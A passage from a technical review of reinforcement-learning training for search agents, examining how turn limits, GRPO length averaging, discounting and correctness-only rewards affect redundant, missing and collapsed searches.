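Context length imposes a similar limit. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a research agent that keeps everything it retrieves can run out of context within ten steps. The company let its agent discard documents it no longer needed. In an early comparison, a model trained this way took 30% more steps and performed better, so the context limit had been cutting off useful work.

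Raising a limit doesn't always help as much. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compares reasoning models, without search, under limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per response. Responses were nearly twice as long under the higher limit, with only marginal gains in reward. A limit can therefore reduce waste that the reward doesn't penalize, but how much useful work it also removes depends on where it is set.

### Averaging over tokens

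GRPO as originally defined averages the training signal within each rollout before averaging over the group. If rollout $i$ has advantage $A_i$ and the model wrote $L_i$ of its tokens, each of those tokens gets a push of

$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}.$$

Each token in a correct rollout of 100 tokens therefore gets four times the push of a token in a correct rollout of 400. If both rollouts are wrong, each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the punishment. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this preference for short right answers and long wrong ones a length bias. They also found the division by length in five popular open implementations of PPO, although the standard PPO formula doesn't include it. Search-R1's published formulas for PPO and GRPO both include it.

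If an extra search has no effect on accuracy and right and wrong rollouts are equally likely to contain it, the two halves of this bias cancel on average, so there is no steady pressure to search less. The bias matters when, partway through a rollout, the agent is already more or less likely than usual to succeed.

Take a question that the agent gets right 60% of the time, where the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.49. Partway through, the agent can answer at once, for a total of 100 tokens, or make one more search that changes nothing, for a total of 150. The average advantage is the agent's chance of success from that point, minus 0.6, divided by 0.49. Dividing again by length gives the average push per token:

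| Position | Answer now | Search again | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has found the answer, 90% likely to be right | +0.0061 | +0.0041 | answer |
| Has found nothing useful, 20% likely to be right | −0.0082 | −0.0054 | search again |

So averaging within rollouts can discourage redundant searches that confirm an answer the agent already has, such as the third search in the Britney Spears rollout. It can also discourage useful searches. In the first row, even a check that raised the chance of success from 90% to 100% would get only +0.0054 per token, less than answering at once. And if an agent is stuck, averaging can encourage it to keep searching without success. This calculation ignores clipping and how learning on one question affects others, so it is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its strength.

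Masking weakens the effect on searching. Because Search-R1 excludes retrieved passages from the training signal, a search that returns 500 tokens adds only the query and the reasoning around it to $L_i$. An agent could shorten its rollouts just as much by reasoning less, without searching less.

Liu and colleagues tested the bias on mathematics problems, without tools. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Under Dr. GRPO, they grew much less, and wrong answers to test questions were substantially shorter. This matches the second row of the table, since ordinary GRPO penalizes a wrong answer less per token the longer it is.

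In experiments with research agents, dividing by length appears to shorten rollouts, whereas in Dr. GRPO removing the division shortened responses. Nguyen and colleagues started from a method that gave every step in a rollout the full advantage, so a 20-step rollout had four times the total weight of a 5-step one. In their 8-billion-parameter agent, tool calls rose rapidly, many of them identical repeats, while the training reward and test scores fell. When they divided each rollout's advantage by its number of steps, tool use grew moderately and performance improved. The settings differ in many ways, but the contrast shows that no form of averaging reliably produces fewer calls.

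Nguyen and colleagues attribute the repeated calls to long rollouts, which they say dominated training and became more frequent even when they failed. *Ring-Zero* similarly attributes the growth in its response length to giving long outputs more total weight. The extra weight explains why training might become unstable, but not why the agent repeated itself more. A failed rollout has a negative advantage, so giving it more weight should make its repeated calls rarer. It seems at least as likely that training collapsed and the repetition was a symptom.

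Wang and colleagues trained their computer-use agent with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the training signals from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, so the length bias matters little. In GSPO, clipping removes much more of the signal and correct responses dominate what remains, so responses keep getting shorter. This effect, rather than the step limit, could explain part of the shortening in *CUA-GYM*. An agent that packs three clicks into one turn writes less reasoning between them, so each token in its correct rollouts would be reinforced more strongly.

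### Better queries and planning

An agent may also search less because it learns to write better queries, since one good query can replace several lookups. A correctness-only reward can teach this because better queries lead to correct answers more often. The drop in searches is a side effect, and it comes mainly from avoiding retries after bad queries and combining lookups. Better queries do little to stop an agent from habitually checking answers after its earlier searches have succeeded.

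In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a pattern that fits this idea. They studied agents that could run code while solving problems, mostly in mathematics. Deliberative agents reason at length before each tool call and make fewer calls, while reactive agents reason briefly and call the tool often. The strongest agents were consistently deliberative, and the weaker ones were mostly reactive. More than 70% of the deliberative agents' calls succeeded, a much higher share than for the reactive agents.

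Yu and colleagues conclude that careful reasoning before a call makes tool use more effective. But they observed the modes in agents trained from different models and with different recipes, rather than making one model more or less deliberative. The cause could run the other way, since a more capable agent gets working code on the first attempt and has less reason to call again. Differences between the recipes could also have produced both the higher scores and the fewer calls. The better recipes subtracted up to 1 from the reward as a response approached the maximum length, which may discourage long series of calls, and allowed larger updates in favour of successful actions.

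Even apart from the length penalty, none of these rewards depended on correctness alone, because every recipe added 0.1 for each tool call, up to a cap. The deliberative agents made fewer calls despite that bonus, so something else must have outweighed it, but the experiment doesn't show what.

The success rate is also a weak measure of redundant searching. A call counted as successful if it executed correctly, so a search for a fact the agent had already read would still count as a success.

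### Answers the agent already knows

An agent can learn during training to answer more questions without searching, as the one in *SAAS* did. Search-R1's comparison models give indirect evidence of this. On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly scored 0.134, and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 0.297. The model can't simply have memorised the test questions, because it wasn't trained on them, but part of the gain could come from learning to phrase answers the way exact match requires. Search still raised the score to 0.480.

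Models may have memorized some answers before search training. Nguyen and colleagues found existing multi-hop training questions too easy for their models even without search, and suspect that earlier training data contained many of them. They wrote harder questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes needed up to 50 tool calls.

Better memory makes some searches redundant, but it doesn't by itself discourage them. According to Hu and colleagues' equation, once the agent is as accurate without searching as with it, training no longer pushes it to search but doesn't push it to stop either, so an existing tendency to search can persist.

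Yu and colleagues did see a model almost completely stop running code during training, despite the bonus of 0.1 per call. The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that another developer had already trained for long reasoning. It rarely ran code even at the start, because it could solve mathematics problems well without it. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in calls to the model's habit of relying on its own reasoning, and report that such models do use search engines for facts they can't work out. If the model's occasional calls also made it less accurate, the equation would predict the same fall.

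### Discounting the reward

Search-R1 sets the discount factor, $\gamma$, to 1, but Moonshot AI uses a value below 1 in Kimi-Researcher, which trains mainly with REINFORCE and rewards for the final outcome. In a correct rollout with $T$ steps and outcome reward $r$, step $i$ earns

$$r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}.$$

Two correct rollouts thus get the same reward for their last step, but the shorter one gets more for its first. Moonshot AI states that the discount is meant to promote efficiency. It therefore acts as an added penalty on length, even though the formula has no explicit penalty per search, and any reduction in Kimi-Researcher's searching isn't evidence about a correctness-only reward. The company doesn't give the value of $\gamma$ or the number of steps the agent would take without the discount.

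Discounting discourages redundant searches. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being right if it answers now. One more step multiplies the reward by $\gamma$, so it increases the expected reward only if the chance of success rises above $0.8/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.995$ the threshold is 80.4%, and with $\gamma=0.95$ it is 84.2%. A search that changes nothing always lowers the expected reward, but so does one that raises the chance of success but not above the threshold, or that only adds support for an answer that is already right.

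*IterResearch* (2025) uses a discount factor of 0.995 for a research agent and gives an example of two successful rollouts, one of 5 steps and one of 20. The third step earns 0.99 in the 5-step rollout and 0.918 in the 20-step one. This difference is small compared with that between a right and a wrong answer, so a mild discount should mostly act as a tie-breaker between rollouts that are equally likely to succeed.

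*PORTool* (2025) compares several values of the discount factor $\gamma$ in an agent with more than one tool. With $\gamma=0.95$, the agent ended up making the fewest tool calls and had the highest outcome reward. With $\gamma=1$, it made more calls, even where its outcome reward became competitive. This is fairly good evidence that discounting removed calls that contributed little. With $\gamma=0$, the outcome influenced only the last step, and the agent learned more slowly and did worse.

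Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With smaller values of the discount factor $\gamma$, the model took fewer turns and came close to binary search, which halves the remaining range with every guess. They point out that GRPO treats the whole interaction as a single action, which effectively fixes $\gamma$ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. Earlier work with GRPO had adjusted the turn limit instead.

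Stronger discounting can make answers less accurate. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports shorter reasoning at the same average accuracy, in models without tools. But for each model it selected a discount factor whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run, which makes equal accuracy more likely. When it varied the discount factor on school mathematics problems, lower values, which discount more strongly, reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

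According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training software for language models sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1. Discounting is therefore unlikely to explain a fall in searches unless the developers report that they changed this setting.

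## The waste that remains after training

Turn limits, length averaging and discounting can all shorten rollouts, but agents trained on correct answers still make some needless searches after training. They also skip searches they need, and some smaller agents search exactly once whatever the question.

### Duplicate, invalid and missing searches

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined agents that they had trained on exact match alone. They followed the Search-R1 recipe closely, using GRPO and the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and then inspected rollouts on the seven standard test sets. They call a rollout deficient if it has at least one of these faults:

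- The agent never searches, although the question requires outside information.
- The agent sends the same query more than once.
- The agent attempts an invalid search, with broken tags or a query that is blank or only punctuation.

By this definition, 23.36% of the 3B agent's rollouts were deficient. That figure includes missing searches, which are under-search, and broken tags, which are formatting mistakes, so it isn't a redundancy rate. The definition leaves out reworded repeats and checks on answers the agent has already found. Ye and colleagues' judge did count such calls, and it flagged something removable in 83% of the GAIA rollouts it assessed.

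Deficient rollouts did much worse. In the table, "answer retrieved" means that the search results contained a reference answer.

| Agent | Rollouts | Answer retrieved | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | deficient | 43.23% | 19.78% |
| 3B | all others | 64.48% | 52.04% |
| 7B | deficient | 37.43% | 17.4% |
| 7B | all others | 67.92% | 56.90% |

Part of the gap in retrieval arises because a rollout without a search can't retrieve anything. The exact-match figures are also inconsistent. Weighting the 3B agent's two scores by the share of rollouts in each group gives 44.5% overall, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0%. The same calculation for retrieval matches the reported 59.5%. If the 19.78% exact-match score is right, the other rollouts should score about 41%, which would still leave a gap of 21 points.

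Hard questions could produce both the faults and the wrong answers, so even a gap that large doesn't show that the faults caused the errors. For example, if the search engine can't find a page about an obscure person, the agent may repeat its query and then guess wrongly, but it would probably have guessed wrongly without the repeat.

Most failures to retrieve the answer had some other cause. Only 33.3% of the 3B agent's failures and 19.58% of the 7B agent's occurred alongside any of the faults. From the retrieval figures, we calculate that about 11% of the 7B agent's rollouts were deficient, roughly half the 3B agent's rate.

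### A first stage for finding evidence

Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA, splits training in two. In the first stage, a rollout earns 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent answers. The second stage returns to exact match. The results for the 3B model were:

| Training | Deficient rollouts | Answer retrieved | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match throughout | 23.36% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
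| DeSA, after the first stage | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after the second stage | 6.96% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

The second stage halved the deficient share even though its reward depended only on the answer. Training with the same reward therefore left far fewer faults when it started from an agent that already searched well. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding with image and code tools that an agent's starting habits affect which habits survive training. But the overall rate doesn't show which faults became rarer. It would fall even if the agent only stopped breaking its tags and repeated just as many queries.

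The first-stage reward doesn't discourage extra searches, and each one is another chance to retrieve the right string. After about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while retrieval kept improving, so Wang and colleagues switched to the second stage just before the drop.

Another version of the training subtracted 0.2 in the first stage from the reward of any rollout with a deficient search. After that stage, 5.09% of rollouts were deficient, compared with 14.60% without the penalty, but the final average score was lower (0.347 against 0.363). Retrieval had lagged during training, so the penalty may have discouraged useful searches along with the deficient ones.

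The gain in accuracy is less certain than the fall in faults. DeSA raised the 3B model's average accuracy across the seven test sets from 0.336 to 0.363, but about 60% of that gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the average gain shrinks from 0.027 to 0.013.

### Search counts and what a question needs

An agent that avoids duplicate searches can still search too often on easy questions. The retraining runs from May 2026 compared how often 16 agents searched on three single-hop and three multi-hop test sets, using each agent's best-scoring checkpoint.

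| Agents | Searches, single-hop | Searches, multi-hop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the eight 3B agents | about 1.0 | about 1.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| The other three 3B agents, all instruct | 1.37 to 2.24 | 1.97 to 2.78 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| All eight 7B agents | 1.29 to 2.03 | 1.98 to 2.87 | 0.62 to 0.87 |

The first group includes all four 3B base models and one instruct model. These agents averaged one search per question on both PopQA and MuSiQue. Since MuSiQue questions need at least two facts, one search is usually too few. The agents probably also search needlessly on questions they could answer from memory, so their steady average could hide both too few searches and too many.

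The 7B agents adapted to multi-hop questions by running 0.6 to 0.9 more searches. That is less than one search per extra fact, but a good query sometimes returns two facts, and an agent may already know one of them.

The agents seem to adjust their searching much less to what they already know. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, a 7B model answering from memory scored 0.408 on TriviaQA and 0.140 on PopQA. If agents skipped searches for facts they remembered, they should search noticeably less on TriviaQA. But agents trained on NQ averaged 1.29 searches on TriviaQA and 1.34 on PopQA, and those trained on HotpotQA averaged 1.43 and 1.55. These averages include the 3B agents, whose number of searches never varied. Excluding them would widen the gap, but it would still be small.

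Agents trained on HotpotQA made about 0.2 more searches than those trained on NQ. The increase was fairly even across datasets, from 0.13 on TriviaQA to 0.30 on MuSiQue, so harder training questions mostly taught the agents to search more in general. The extra searches on single-hop questions are the most likely to be waste, although some may have made up for a bad first result.

### Telling the agent its limit

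Four pairs of these runs tested whether stating the maximum number of searches in the prompt would reduce needless searches. All used the 3B instruct model and rewarded format as well as correctness. The limit was three searches, though agents could exceed it.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Searches, limit hidden → stated | Score, limit hidden → stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | HotpotQA | 3.98 → 1.80 | 0.403 → 0.329 |
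| PPO | NQ | 3.67 → 2.24 | 0.356 → 0.359 |
| GRPO | HotpotQA | 1.40 → 1.55 | 0.342 → 0.354 |
| GRPO | NQ | 1.14 → 1.58 | 0.334 → 0.350 |

Stating the limit made the PPO agents search less and the GRPO agents search more, so all four ended up making between about 1.5 and 2.3 searches per question. The PPO agent trained on NQ made 1.4 fewer searches per question without scoring any worse, which suggests that most of the searches it dropped were redundant. The one trained on HotpotQA made 2.2 fewer and scored 7 points lower, so some of the searches it dropped were probably useful.

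Each comparison uses a single pair of runs, and a score from one checkpoint can easily vary by a point or two. The loss of 7 points is harder to dismiss as noise. A stated limit gives the agent no information about which questions need more searches, so it isn't surprising that the limit mainly moved the average.

### Rewarding confident searches

An agent can also search needlessly and fail to search when it should in the same rollout. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues found both problems in Search-R1, which could have skipped more than a quarter of its searches and was wrong in about a third of the steps it took without searching. They judged the steps without a search against reference answers written by GPT-4o.

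Search-R1 under-searched even on questions where it searched often. When it searched four times, 48.7% of its steps without a search were wrong. The agent was looking up some facts it could have supplied from memory while skipping searches it needed.

Wu and colleagues suspected that agents are poor judges of what they know, and looked for a sign of this in the model's probabilities. They measured confidence as the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in its search calls. Among rollouts on the same question, the more confident ones were usually at least as accurate as the others, and up to 3.8 points more accurate on HotpotQA.

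Their method, β-GRPO, makes the reward depend on confidence. A correct rollout that searches earns 1 only if its confidence is above 0.4, while a correct rollout with no search still earns 1 as before. They took a trained 3B Search-R1 agent and trained it for 200 more steps, with either this reward or the ordinary one.

| Reward in the extra training | Over-search | Under-search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
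| Correct answer | 21.10% | 42.04% | 0.309 |
| Correct answer and confident searches | 19.89% | 34.71% | 0.344 |

Over-search barely changed. Under-search changed more, which is surprising because the new condition applies only to rollouts that search. One possible reason is that the confidence measure includes the search tags, so training to raise it makes the opening tag more probable and the agent searches more readily.

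High confidence also doesn't mean a search is necessary. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the agent copies the question about a Brazilian football club into its query almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99. Copied text is easy to predict, so the reward may favour plain queries more than good decisions about when to search. The method also failed when Wu and colleagues trained a model from scratch, probably because early searches rarely had high enough confidence to be rewarded.

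An ablation in *MetaRAG* gives some idea of the trade-off between score and number of searches. A version that corrected only over-search averaged 1.33 searches and scored 41.3, while one that corrected only under-search averaged 2.56 searches and scored 42.4. A gain of about one point may justify almost twice as many searches, but a reward that depends only on correctness would favour the second agent however many searches it made.

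### Correctness-only and step-by-step rewards

DeSA and β-GRPO suggest that agents need some guidance about the search itself. The strongest evidence against this comes from *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, which compared an exact-match reward alone with three methods that credit each step separately. GiGPO compares steps taken from similar positions in different rollouts. IGPO rewards a step for raising the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Tree-GRPO compares branches that begin with the same steps.

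All four methods used the same code, the same 9,000 multi-hop questions and a limit of four tool-call turns. The comparison covered five combinations of three models and two tool-call formats. Training on exact match alone had the highest average score in three of the five. In one of those three, with Qwen3-8B, it scored 49.49 and IGPO scored 49.12. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO each scored highest in one of the other two. IGPO was the least reliable, falling to 29.70 with a Qwen2.5 base model.

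The simplest reward was therefore at least competitive on accuracy. To see how it affected the searches, the study used 2,000 further questions with marked evidence documents. At each step of a trained agent's rollout, the untrained model was also given the history and generated its own next query. In the table, recall is the share of marked documents retrieved, and overlap is the share of retrieved documents that an earlier step had already returned.

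| Training | Search turns | Recall, untrained → trained | Overlap, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match alone | 2.00 | 41.73% → 37.23% | 7.87% → 4.20% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 40.00% → 49.58% | 7.64% → 10.48% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.62% → 43.09% | 36.02% → 40.15% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 42.55% → 39.76% | 8.66% → 26.51% |

Training on exact match alone nearly halved the overlap, which is good evidence that a correctness-only reward can reduce searches that bring back what the agent has already read. Such a search uses one of only four turns, so it can keep the agent from reaching an answer. But recall also fell, so the new queries reached different documents without finding the evidence more often. A search that returns three new but irrelevant pages is wasted even though it lowers the overlap.

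The three step-by-step methods all increased overlap, but comparing them with each other is risky because IGPO's rollouts were longer, which left more earlier documents to repeat. The untrained model had 36% overlap when it continued from IGPO's histories, so most of IGPO's 40% wasn't due to the trained model's choice of queries.

The study concludes that step-by-step credit can over-correct. GiGPO discounts the reward, so steps near the end of a rollout get more of it. Its agents wrote better queries but explored less. IGPO adds a reward at every step. When the answer is wrong, these rewards dominate, and the agent learns to keep searching. With Qwen3-8B, the IGPO agent took far more search turns than one trained on exact match alone, but did not score higher.

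However, none of the three methods was designed to identify redundant searches. *AutoSearch* (2026) similarly argues that earlier correctness rewards and step rewards overlooked over-searching. In a more direct test, HiPRAG, Wu and colleagues add a bonus based on the share of steps that are neither over-search nor under-search. The agent receives the bonus only if its answer and format are correct. In their experiments this raised accuracy and lowered the over-search rate, though that rate depends heavily on who measures it, as the figures from *SAAS* showed. The controlled comparison is therefore evidence against step-by-step credit as a general remedy, but it is less informative about rewards that target redundancy.

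In the same study, correctness-only training did less well when the limit rose from 4 turns to 32 in both training and testing. The agent trained on exact match alone went from about two search turns to about eight, and its score was roughly 5% lower. The study attributes this to unstable training over long rollouts, which could explain the lower score. But the agent had answered more questions of the same kind correctly with a quarter of the searches, so the four-turn limit probably accounted for much of its apparent restraint.

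### Long searches on hard questions

Agents built for difficult research questions search far more, and most of their searches turn up nothing new. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' comparison of six open models, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches added no new marked evidence. After an agent had found its first document containing the answer, 58% to 74% of its later searches added nothing.

These six released models were trained in various ways, so their waste can't be attributed to a correctness-only reward. But they all answered the same 830 questions, so comparing them can hold question difficulty fixed, which helps with the problem in Wang and colleagues' data.

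The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Within each model, wrong rollouts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. Most of the extra length came after the last search that found anything new.

The pattern also held when models answered the same question differently: those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average. Difficulty alone can't explain this gap, since the models faced the same question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless interpret long searching as a symptom of failure at least as much as a cause. In 48–64% of the wrong rollouts, the agent never found a document containing the answer, so it had good reason to keep looking. Stopping it earlier would save money but wouldn't correct its answer.

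Repeated queries have a similar explanation. They were rare: 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's consecutive queries and at most 1.5% of the other models' once malformed calls were excluded. On the same question, models that repeated themselves more were less likely to find the answer document, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for differences between models. Weaker models may both repeat more and search worse. Repetition no longer predicted wrong answers once the analysis controlled for how much evidence a model had found.

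This makes a purely causal reading of the DeSA figures less plausible. Duplicate searches matter mainly as a sign that the agent has failed to find something, and a better query would help more than not searching. The finding also suggests where agents could search less. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that capping every rollout at 20 searches could preserve 86–92% of each model's accuracy. This is an upper bound because it assumes that an agent cut off after finding the answer document would still answer correctly.

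### Over-calling before agent training

Some of the waste may be present before anyone trains a model to search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on requests with a set of general tools available. The models made a tool call 92–99% of the time when one was right, but held back only 2–42% of the time when they should have. In one example, a user asks for something on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool instead of asking for those details.

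To look for a cause, Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They found features associated with calling and with not calling, and let $m$ be the average strength of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted

$$\Pr(\text{call})=\sigma(\beta m+\beta_0),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. If only the features mattered, $\beta_0$ would be zero, and a model with equally strong features on both sides would call half the time. In all six models $\beta_0$ was positive. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had an 89% chance of calling when the two sides were equal.

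The exact size of this offset isn't very meaningful, because what counts as equal depends on which features go into each average. Shifting the models' activity to cancel the offset gives better evidence. This raised accuracy on the requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, but in one of those five it damaged correct calls enough to lower overall accuracy.

Qwen3.5-4B already had this preference after pretraining alone. At that stage it made a call on 64.2% of the requests where it should have asked for details, compared with 60.4% for the finished model, so later training slightly reduced the habit instead of creating it. According to Hu and colleagues' equation, such a habit should survive correctness-only training wherever the extra calls don't affect the answer.

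This evidence applies only indirectly to search agents, because these were single decisions about general tools, and the alternative to calling a tool was asking the user a question. Not every model is biased toward calling tools, either. The Llama model that Song and colleagues trained never searched without a special first training stage.

A related pattern appears when models use code tools on mathematics problems. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, split school problems by how often each model solved them without tools. Models that had been through reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 tool calls on the easy problems and 1.57 on the hard ones. Ordinary open models averaged 0.86 and 0.93. Neither group made many more calls on hard problems than on easy ones. The two groups contain different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning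 added the calls.

Zeng and colleagues also had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, to measure how reliably the models could solve it alone. When given tools, Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it had solved without them more than 90% of the time. Having tools seemed to lower accuracy on easy problems, by 3 to 14 points on average depending on the group. Some of this drop is probably an artefact, because the researchers used the same tool-free attempts both to choose the easy problems and as the baseline for comparison. A model that got lucky in those attempts would look worse with tools even if the tools did no harm.

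Reasoning before deciding whether to make a call appears to help. When Shi and colleagues let Qwen3.5-4B reason first, its accuracy on requests that needed no call rose from 36% to 59%, while its accuracy on other requests fell by less than a point. The offset remained, but the model recognised missing details more clearly. Search-R1's prompt already requires reasoning before each search, so a lack of opportunity to reason can't alone explain why its agents still over-search.

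## Fewer searches with worse answers or hidden failure

An agent may search less after training because it has dropped searches it didn't need, but also because it relies on out-of-date memory, its output has degenerated, or it has stopped giving answers. Accuracy on the training questions can stay high when the agent relies on out-of-date memory, and can stay high for a while when its output degenerates.

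### Answers from memory

Take the question "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", put to an agent that trains on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reference answer is Angela Merkel, who left office in December 2021. The agent remembers her name, and a search would return the same one. Suppose it is right 98% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search, because a passage occasionally misleads it. If half of its rollouts use search, Hu and colleagues' equation gives

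$$\frac{dI}{dt}=0.5\times0.5\times(0.95-0.98)=-0.0075.$$

Training therefore slowly moves the agent towards answering from memory. Its search count falls and its accuracy rises a little, as a developer would hope. This becomes a problem when someone connects the agent to a current search engine and asks the same question in 2022. Olaf Scholz is now chancellor, so rollouts that answer from the old memory are always wrong, although a search could find the right answer.

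Old reference answers can also train a model to give outdated answers. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and may well have learned the answer "Olaf Scholz", but exact match against a 2018 reference answer would give it a reward of 0.

Training can also make answering from memory more competitive with searching. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for correct answers on TriviaQA raised its exact match by 27.1% on TriviaQA and 12.2% on NQ, but by only 1.5% on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. The model had learned to make better use of the knowledge already stored in its weights, which wouldn't help with a fact that changed afterwards.

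*LiveSearchBench* (2025) gives some idea of how many standard test questions a model can answer from memory. Given enough attempts per question without search, models often did as well as they did in a single attempt with search, or better. This comparison favors memory, since only one of the attempts has to be right. But reinforcement learning can make a model's occasional right answers more frequent, so the result roughly indicates how far training could replace searches with recall.

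### Tests on new and invented facts

*LiveSearchBench* also tests agents on facts that are too recent for them to have memorized. It builds questions from the differences between copies of Wikidata taken three months apart. One batch is from late 2021 and the other from mid-2025, and each has 300 questions at three levels of difficulty. The scores below are exact-match scores for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, averaged over the three levels.

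| Method | 2021 facts | 2025 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation | 40.3% | 22.4% |
| Search-R1, trained from the base model | 51.2% | 25.0% |

The trained agent's score was 51% lower on the newer facts, but most of that drop probably has little to do with the agent skipping searches and relying on memory. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation always searches, and its score was 44% lower. Newly added subjects often have little coverage in search indexes, and *LiveSearchBench* notes that the two batches may differ in difficulty.

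The single-hop questions are more suggestive. The 7B Search-R1 agent scored slightly above ordinary retrieval on the 2021 facts (68.7% against 66.0%) but below it on the 2025 facts (28.0% against 35.3%). The 14B agent tied with ordinary retrieval on the older facts and fell about five points behind on the newer ones, though the 3B agents didn't fall behind there. Agents that sometimes answered from outdated memory when they should have searched would produce this pattern. But each batch has only 150 single-hop questions, so a seven-point gap could be chance, and poor queries could explain it just as well as skipped searches.

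A model cannot answer questions about invented facts from memory. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a test called FictionalHot from a tenth of the questions in the seven standard test sets. They had GPT-5 replace the real names with invented ones (Taylor Swift became Lila Starling) and write encyclopedia pages about the new subjects. They added these pages to the 2018 Wikipedia.

The 7B Search-R1 agent scored 0.393 on NQ and 0.034 on FictionalHot. A 7B model answering directly scored 0.001 on FictionalHot, so memory was almost no help. But ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which searches on every question, scored only 0.012. Li and colleagues' own agent, trained to judge each search result before continuing, reached only 0.061. Such low scores across every method may mean that the search engine is missing the new pages or that exact-match scoring is rejecting reasonable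 answers. The test shows that high scores on the old questions don't carry over to invented ones, but not that the agent stopped searching.

There is some anecdotal evidence that agents stop searching too early. *SearchGym* describes how two other agents, ASearcher and Kimi-K2, handled a question about invented subjects, which they couldn't answer from memory. Both ended their searches early when they met unfamiliar terms and guessed a generic answer such as "English".

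*ConvMem* (2026) gives an example of a model overriding the text it was given. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning to read long documents in pieces, and it had no search engine. Its document named a film-maker as Lev Yilmaz, but it answered "Levni Yilmaz", which was also the reference answer. *ConvMem* treats the reference as a typo that the model had memorised, though the model might instead have known a longer form of the name. Either way, exact-match scoring would reward an answer that differed from the document.

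A model that fails on altered facts may not be reciting the original ones from memory, so its wrong answers are worth checking. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on reading documents, without search. The models did worse when the documents used invented names, but their wrong answers rarely matched the original real-world facts.

Real changes are harder still, because the question may contain no sign of them. *BlindToChange* (2026) points out that an agent has to suspect its memory is out of date before it will search for the change. Searching isn't always enough, either. *BlindToChange* cites Ouyang and colleagues, who found that outdated documents made answers worse even when the search also returned current ones.

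One remedy is to train on questions that memory can't answer. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in generated worlds of fictional people, with questions about relationships such as the sister of the friend of Alice's parent. An agent can't earn a reward by recalling real facts, so training doesn't favour memory over search. But the agent also can't learn from these worlds when its memory of the real world is good enough to answer without searching.

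### Right answers from a broken agent

In the retraining runs from May 2026 that ended in collapse, the score and the search count typically both peaked within the first 50 to 200 steps and later crashed. The agents' reasoning broke down before the score fell. One run trained a 3B instruct model on HotpotQA with GRPO and a format reward. When asked which of *Jewish Currents* and *Card Player* is a quarterly progressive magazine, the agent began in ordinary English, then drifted into fragments of program code and many writing systems. It still answered "Jewish Currents" and earned the reward. On another question, it correctly named Donald Trump as Jared Kushner's father-in-law after similar gibberish.

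In that run, 88 responses with more than 30 characters from non-Latin scripts still gave correct answers and were rewarded. A matching run on NQ has several hundred more. The character count is a crude test because it misses gibberish in English and could flag a sound response that quotes a Japanese title, but the printed examples leave little doubt that the reasoning had failed.

A broken agent can still answer correctly. It has an even chance on a question with two options, it can recall a famous fact without reasoning, and a useful passage from an earlier search may still be in its context. Each correct answer then reinforces the gibberish, because GRPO applies the rollout's positive advantage to every token the model wrote.

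Later, the agent often gave no answer. Some responses were rows of exclamation marks, and the scoring program recorded the answer as "and". That word probably came from the software's reminder to put the answer between an opening tag and a closing tag. The score dropped only when such failures became common.

### How GRPO training collapses

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, attribute collapses under GRPO to what they call lazy likelihood displacement. In their runs, the probability of correct rollouts, which training should increase, stopped rising and then fell even while the reward was still going up.

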